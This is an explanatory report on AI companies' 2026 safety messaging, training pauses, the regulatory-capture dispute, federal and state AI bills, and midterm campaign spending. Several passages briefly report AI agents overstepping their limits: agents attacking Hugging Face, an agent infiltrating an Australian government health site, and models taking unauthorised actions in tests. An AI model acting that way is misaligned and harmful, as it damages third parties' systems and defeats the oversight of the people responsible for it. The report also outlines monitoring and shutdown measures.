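Altman warned about concentrated power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicted widespread flourishing but said it was not guaranteed and depended partly on who held power. In June, OpenAI said a future with broadly distributed power would be safer. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that by August Altman was worrying publicly about a few companies controlling AI, in comments believed to refer to Amodei.

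This argument fits none of the four messages well. It warns of a danger, but its main remedy is wide access to AI rather than supervision. It also suits a company that wants people to use its products instead of Anthropic's.

Executives' message about jobs changed more clearly. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Ma reports that by August 2026 he was calling it a multiplier of output, and Altman had also softened his language, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. According to gentic.news, Altman told CNBC that AI companies' "destroy all jobs" messaging was "terrible".

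The approaching share sales could explain the softer forecasts, since investors may not want to own a company that voters blame for unemployment. But the evidence about jobs was also less alarming than the earlier forecasts, so an honest forecaster with no shares to sell might have softened them too. Angelo cites a February 2026 study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom had seen AI have little effect on their operations. US unemployment was 4.3% that March.

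### From an option to pause to "pacing"

While the language on jobs softened, Anthropic's language on losing control of AI became more urgent. On 4 June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments", not companies acting alone, must decide the rules. Both companies suggested a role for outside supervision, but only Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause.

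Anthropic had also filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), as The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* noted. The article quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the company's suggestion "cost-free" and "perfectly timed for the IPO". He was right that the suggestion required little of Anthropic, which promised only to study the idea and take unspecified actions.

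His point about timing is harder to assess. A share sale could explain both frightening talk about control, which makes the product sound powerful, and reassuring talk about jobs, which calms voters. Both explanations might be correct, but if a share sale can explain any message, no statement could count as evidence against that kind of explanation.

After the Hugging Face attack, the companies' messages became more similar. By 1 September they had settled on "the more anodyne term 'pacing'", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios presented the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" as a joint effort by the companies, although employees' signatures don't commit their employers.

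A week later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, though view counts don't measure how many people it persuaded.

When safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, its leaders responded with reassurance. After Coxon left, Anthropic's head of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) agreed that AI could kill humanity. He was still working for Anthropic when he put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Axios pointed out that anyone who hears a developer say such things will ask why the company is racing to build the technology.

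Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after the resignation, partly answers that question. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, when it began helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He believed a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

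He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same kind of continuing access as employees, without waiting for a law to require it.

Anthropic had raised the option of slowing down in June and had paused some of its own training before Coxon left. The resignation therefore doesn't explain the main idea of Amodei's essay, though it may have affected when he published it.

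Other explanations are commercial. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. If corporate customers care more about reliability than about having the most capable model, slowing down would cost a developer less than it appears to.

Recruitment is a better-documented benefit, because Amodei describes it himself. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Still, if safety attracts good staff, Anthropic would have a reason to talk about it whether or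 not its leaders were sincere.

According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported independent evaluators. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare agreement between the major laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

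Hassabis's employer Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the White House accord later that month, but it did not commit them to slowing down. In his optimistic August manifesto and his praise for the accord, Zuckerberg emphasized AI's benefits and developers supervising themselves much more than Amodei did.

### Training pauses and withheld releases

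Both companies changed their conduct as well as their language. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. According to Fortune (2026), it also introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model and triggers an automatic pause if they can't resolve the alert in that time. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work since April. Axios reports that Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features, and that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Both companies were also slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, "but neither is stopping".

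Accidents explain these steps better than concern about public image does. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during tests with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. A company worried only about its image could have apologised without reassigning its engineers.

Anthropic said no such incident prompted its next announcement. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that on 30 November Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

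Anthropic did less than Amodei wanted the law to require. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, but the company adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He described the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the training delay and would make up some of the lost time.

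The embedded evaluators had started work by then. The safety nonprofit METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and practices, and in November it reported that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding gave Amodei a new reason to ask for a speed limit. But thezvi argues that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

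Asking for a 60-day rule while adopting a 14-day one is not necessarily hypocritical. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would make them all wait. Kaplan made a similar argument in February for dropping the pledge to pause. Yet in November Anthropic delayed training alone, though no pledge required it to. At least in this instance, it acted more cautiously than before even though it had weakened its promises.

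The timing also complicates the claim that Anthropic's warnings were meant to sell shares. The company announced the delay after it had raised $81 billion on 19 November, in the largest share offering on record. A listed company still has an interest in its share price. The shares had fallen below the offering price of $83 the week before the announcement, but were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors showed no sign of punishing the delay, so Anthropic may have sacrificed less than it appeared to.

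A few hours later Altman and Brockman published their own statement. OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and said developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. It said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and complained that it could not tell whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that Altman sounded as if someone else were in charge of OpenAI.

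According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. OpenAI promised to publish its progress on this measure but didn't say what score should trigger a limit.

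Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Neither company named a test result that would make it stop, so these promises are harder to check than Anthropic's 2023 pledge.

The two statements differed most on who should enforce the limits. Amodei asked for legislation and said voluntary action by individual companies was not enough. Altman and Brockman asked developers to agree on common standards and said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they did not ask for a law. OpenAI may still have wanted one, since Lehane had asked for one less than three months earlier. But a reader of only the November statement could easily have concluded that the companies should settle the matter among themselves.

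## What lawmakers and opponents did with the message

A company that asks for safety oversight can't control how politicians respond. In 2026, some members of Congress proposed audits and emergency powers similar to ones that developers had discussed, while others proposed banning superintelligence. President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a hoax, then announced a voluntary agreement with several of the companies that had issued them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that Anthropic's warnings were a way to burden its competitors.

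### The regulatory capture charge

Sacks first made this accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was still AI czar. He said the company was using fear to capture regulators, and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. He returned to the charge in August 2026, when he called the regulator Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, describes the alleged strategy as persuading the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The argument has several steps:

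1. A developer warns that frontier AI is dangerous.
2. The warning makes voters and officials want the government to license or test AI models.
3. Getting approval takes lawyers, auditors and security staff, and much of the cost is the same for a small company as for a large one.
4. The cost therefore takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.
5. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a further problem. They can't monitor or withdraw a model once others have copied it, so they may be unable to obey some rules at all.
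6. Competitors drop out, and the developer that gave the warning gains their customers.

Survey evidence gives the second step some support, since the pessimistic article in the 2024 experiment made readers think federal regulation was more important. The next three steps depend on what a particular law requires and whom it covers. Sacks also makes a claim about motive, but a law's effect on a company's rivals doesn't show whether the company supported it sincerely.

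Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its contents. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate economic power even without regulation, because powerful models take so much computing power to train and run. Open-weight models only partly solve this, since somebody still has to pay for the computers.

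Sacks answered that regulation often results from wealthy industry groups persuading the government to write the rules they want, according to The Indian Express. This does happen, but that doesn't show it happened in this case.

Kahn himself thinks licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture. His example of San Francisco's restaurants shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a health inspection costs little compared with running a restaurant. If testing an AI model were a large share of the cost of building one, the comparison would be weak.

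### Whom the laws cover

Legislators have partly addressed the charge by limiting their bills to the largest developers. Several bills set the cutoff by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually 10²⁶. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, uses the same figure.

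| Bill | Developers covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined after amendments by revenue above $500 million | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
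| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Legislators passed it in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Those above 10²⁶ operations | Still before Congress |

To illustrate how much the exemption matters, suppose that obeying such a law costs every covered company a hypothetical $5 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden if the law exempts companies up to $500 million |
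|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the law could easily ruin a start-up, as Sacks fears. If start-ups are exempt, the heaviest burden falls on a company that has just grown past the threshold. That company pays 1% of its revenue, 100 times the share that the $50 billion company pays. The law therefore still favours the biggest developers over a successful challenger, but paying 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive the challenger out of business.

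The example simplifies the law slightly. Under SB 53, even a company below the revenue threshold must publish a basic report about any model it trains with more than 10²⁶ operations, and must report serious safety incidents.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold is an amount of computing power that few small companies can afford. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so a $5 million compliance bill would add less than 4%. As chips get cheaper, though, the threshold would cover smaller companies. At a quarter of the rental price, a company could reach it for about $35 million.

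A law could still indirectly hurt the companies it exempts. Many small developers build on open-weight models that large companies release for free. If the law discouraged Meta or Nvidia from releasing them, a start-up could lose the models it depends on, even if it never had to file a report. This is probably the best remaining version of Sacks's argument, and a revenue threshold doesn't address it.

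Regulatory capture alone doesn't explain the companies' positions on these bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a model. All three could have afforded to comply more easily than their smaller rivals, so they should have welcomed the bill if they expected it to remove competitors at little expense to themselves. Anthropic was more favourable. It said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later endorsed SB 53. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. Their support grew as the bills shifted from controlling models to requiring developers to publish information about them.

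That pattern suggests another kind of capture, in which companies accept regulation but keep it weak. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory government testing of the most capable models but said the testers should not be able to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 check only whether a company is following its own safety framework, so a company could make its audit easier by writing an undemanding one.

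Auditors' independence is also a problem, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to another. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who plans to reintroduce an AI safety bill in Utah, said legislators there were considering how to prevent this (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In California, OpenAI and Anthropic backed two bills on independent checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. The original draft of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. Such protection would be better evidence of regulatory capture than an audit requirement, because companies could not get it by behaving well on their own.

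### The federal testing body that did not arrive

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, a federal testing body looked likely, and part of the demand for it came from companies that disliked how the government was already intervening. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. A permanent regulator would at least be predictable, so a developer might ask for one even if it wasn't afraid of catastrophe or trying to hinder its competitors.

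In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Under his proposal, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI laboratories would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being sold in the US. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

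The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets. Sacks disliked the idea of government approval. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, he called it the result of America "tying itself in knots". But *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style body.

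*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report that the White House had drafted an executive order, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies wanted to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*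 (2026) that the laboratories had originally wanted federal oversight. Neither SAFA nor a federal testing body appears to have opened by early December.

The plans for SAFA included support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and qualifications for auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing. SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation, which makes the accusation of regulatory capture more serious. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be covered in the first round, but could come under the rules later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that open-weight developers would then face standards they had little part in writing.

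Exempting small companies might not prevent this problem, because a test can also signal quality. Hassabis told Axios that having a model tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". Corporate customers might come to prefer tested models, and an exempt start-up could then lose sales because its model hadn't passed the test.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the laboratories could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His suspicion doesn't show that Amodei wanted to exclude competitors. Still, a safety agreement between the leading companies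 is also an agreement between competitors, and outsiders would need to see its terms to tell whether it restricted competition more than safety required.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. He fears that companies will regulate themselves instead of answering to the state, whereas Sacks fears that they will use the state against their rivals. Someone worried about both would presumably want a law with clear thresholds and a supervisor that the companies don't control.

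### How officials used the warnings

The White House accord of 29 September came closest to letting developers continue in exchange for safety promises. Days earlier, at the United Nations, Trump had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", Fladgate reports. He announced the accord after a lunch with the companies' leaders, who agreed to voluntary measures "in lieu of new federal rules", as Claims Journal put it.

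On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and announced several deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for those controls in place.
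- It would also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, though it remains voluntary.

The accord is weak evidence that voluntary commitments forestalled a law, because Trump already opposed strict regulation and might well have rejected a law without getting any promises in return. The testing body is stronger evidence, because the White House drafted an order and then asked the companies to set standards themselves. Even there, Zuckerberg's and Huang's objections seem to have mattered more than the other companies' willingness to regulate themselves.

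In Congress, the same dangers led to much stricter proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
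| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public |

The FRONTIER Act resembles what Amodei asked for, with outside checks and government power to stop a dangerous model, but the superintelligence ban from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes the kind of pause he calls infeasible and undesirable. One of the ban's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, and METR reported in November that AI was already helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If that criterion alone were enough, the ban could cover models that exist today.

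Gavin Baker predicted that Amodei's warnings would invite restrictive laws, and the ban fits that prediction. But the bill's sponsors could also point to the Hugging Face attack and hostile public opinion, so the bill doesn't show that Amodei's essays were decisive.

Australia's response suggests that accidents can influence governments more than essays do. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, the government announced plans on 10 November for compulsory rules and a regulator to enforce them. The rules would cover security, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government released its review of the incident the same day but has not yet published a draft law.

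Some politicians used AI executives' warnings to criticize the executives themselves. After winning re-election, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own AI risks human extinction, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He treated the warning as serious and as a reason to distrust the executives, much like the member of the public described in the second section, who believes a company's warning but not its assurance.

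### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules. Its backers included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Public First network wanted stricter regulation, and Anthropic and Amodei helped to fund it. NDTV Profit, relaying Bloomberg, gives these totals:

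| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. These candidates would probably have won without its money, so its higher success rate doesn't show that voters preferred its policies. The donations may still have helped it get the winners' attention after the election.

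The two groups fought most directly over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, so money alone is a poor explanation for the result.

The defeat also affected OpenAI. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year, but he withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million after many employees objected. OpenAI had said in June that it did not direct the group's activities, Transformer reports, but Altman defended Brockman's donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors. Anyone considering OpenAI's requests for compulsory safety rules could reasonably ask why its president was funding a campaign against strict ones.

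A group affiliated with Leading the Future admitted that an outside contractor had run fake social media accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The group called the accounts parodies. People who saw such posts might have judged real critics of AI by them.

Candidates did not always agree with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida but publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. It also helped elect Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".

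### What the midterms show about public opinion

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters in 43 cities also approved restrictions on data centres.

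The exit poll's 56% is compatible with the September poll, in which AI ranked last of 13 issues, if voters could call many issues major but had to rank one last. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% could include voters angry about electricity bills and voters who wanted more data centres built. Neither group's answers would show what they thought about supervising frontier AI.

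The national swing to the Democrats makes individual results hard to interpret. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats as Democrats with Public First's help, but many other Democrats won that day without it. Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate race in South Carolina despite support from committees linked to the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the committees' spending at $4.8 million. Republicans were losing that year in places they usually win, so her defeat can't be taken as voters' judgment on AI.

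Primaries are somewhat better evidence because the candidates belong to the same party. Leading the Future concentrated on them, spending $27.38 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The results were mixed. Bores lost in New York, while Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, won in North Carolina. But even in primaries, the candidates differed on more than AI.

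The elections may have done more to change politicians' beliefs about voters than to show what voters think about AI. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be more afraid of opposing voters than of pro-AI spending. If he is right, the results could lead to new laws even if most people voted on other issues. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Executives who wrote the warnings may then have to explain them under oath.

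### Whether a national law will replace the state laws

The main dispute after the election was over federal preemption, a national law that bars states from making their own. Technology companies had sought it for more than a year, and their best-known attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal rules override some of these laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC has this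 power. No court had settled the matter by then. Colorado, however, had replaced its AI law in May while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, argues that differing state rules are particularly costly for small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Like Sacks's argument, his relies on the fixed cost of compliance. It is more convincing for rules that cover ordinary online services than for frontier safety laws, which mostly exempt small companies. Large developers would save the most if one national law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

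The charge of regulatory capture may therefore fit preemption better than licensing. A developer could sincerely call for national regulation and still gain if a mild federal law overrode stricter state ones. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Several AI safety groups opposed the draft, although Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill yet.

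The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a narrower clause that would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

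A federal floor would remove most of the benefit that large developers could get from preemption, because they would have to obey both the national law and any stricter state law. If Anthropic and OpenAI support the revised bill, their requests for regulation will be harder to dismiss as a way to escape state laws. Turning against it would strengthen the critics' case, though the companies may have good reasons to do so, since conflicting rules can waste effort without making anyone safer.

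Any bill still needs Republican votes. Senators usually block a bill with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.
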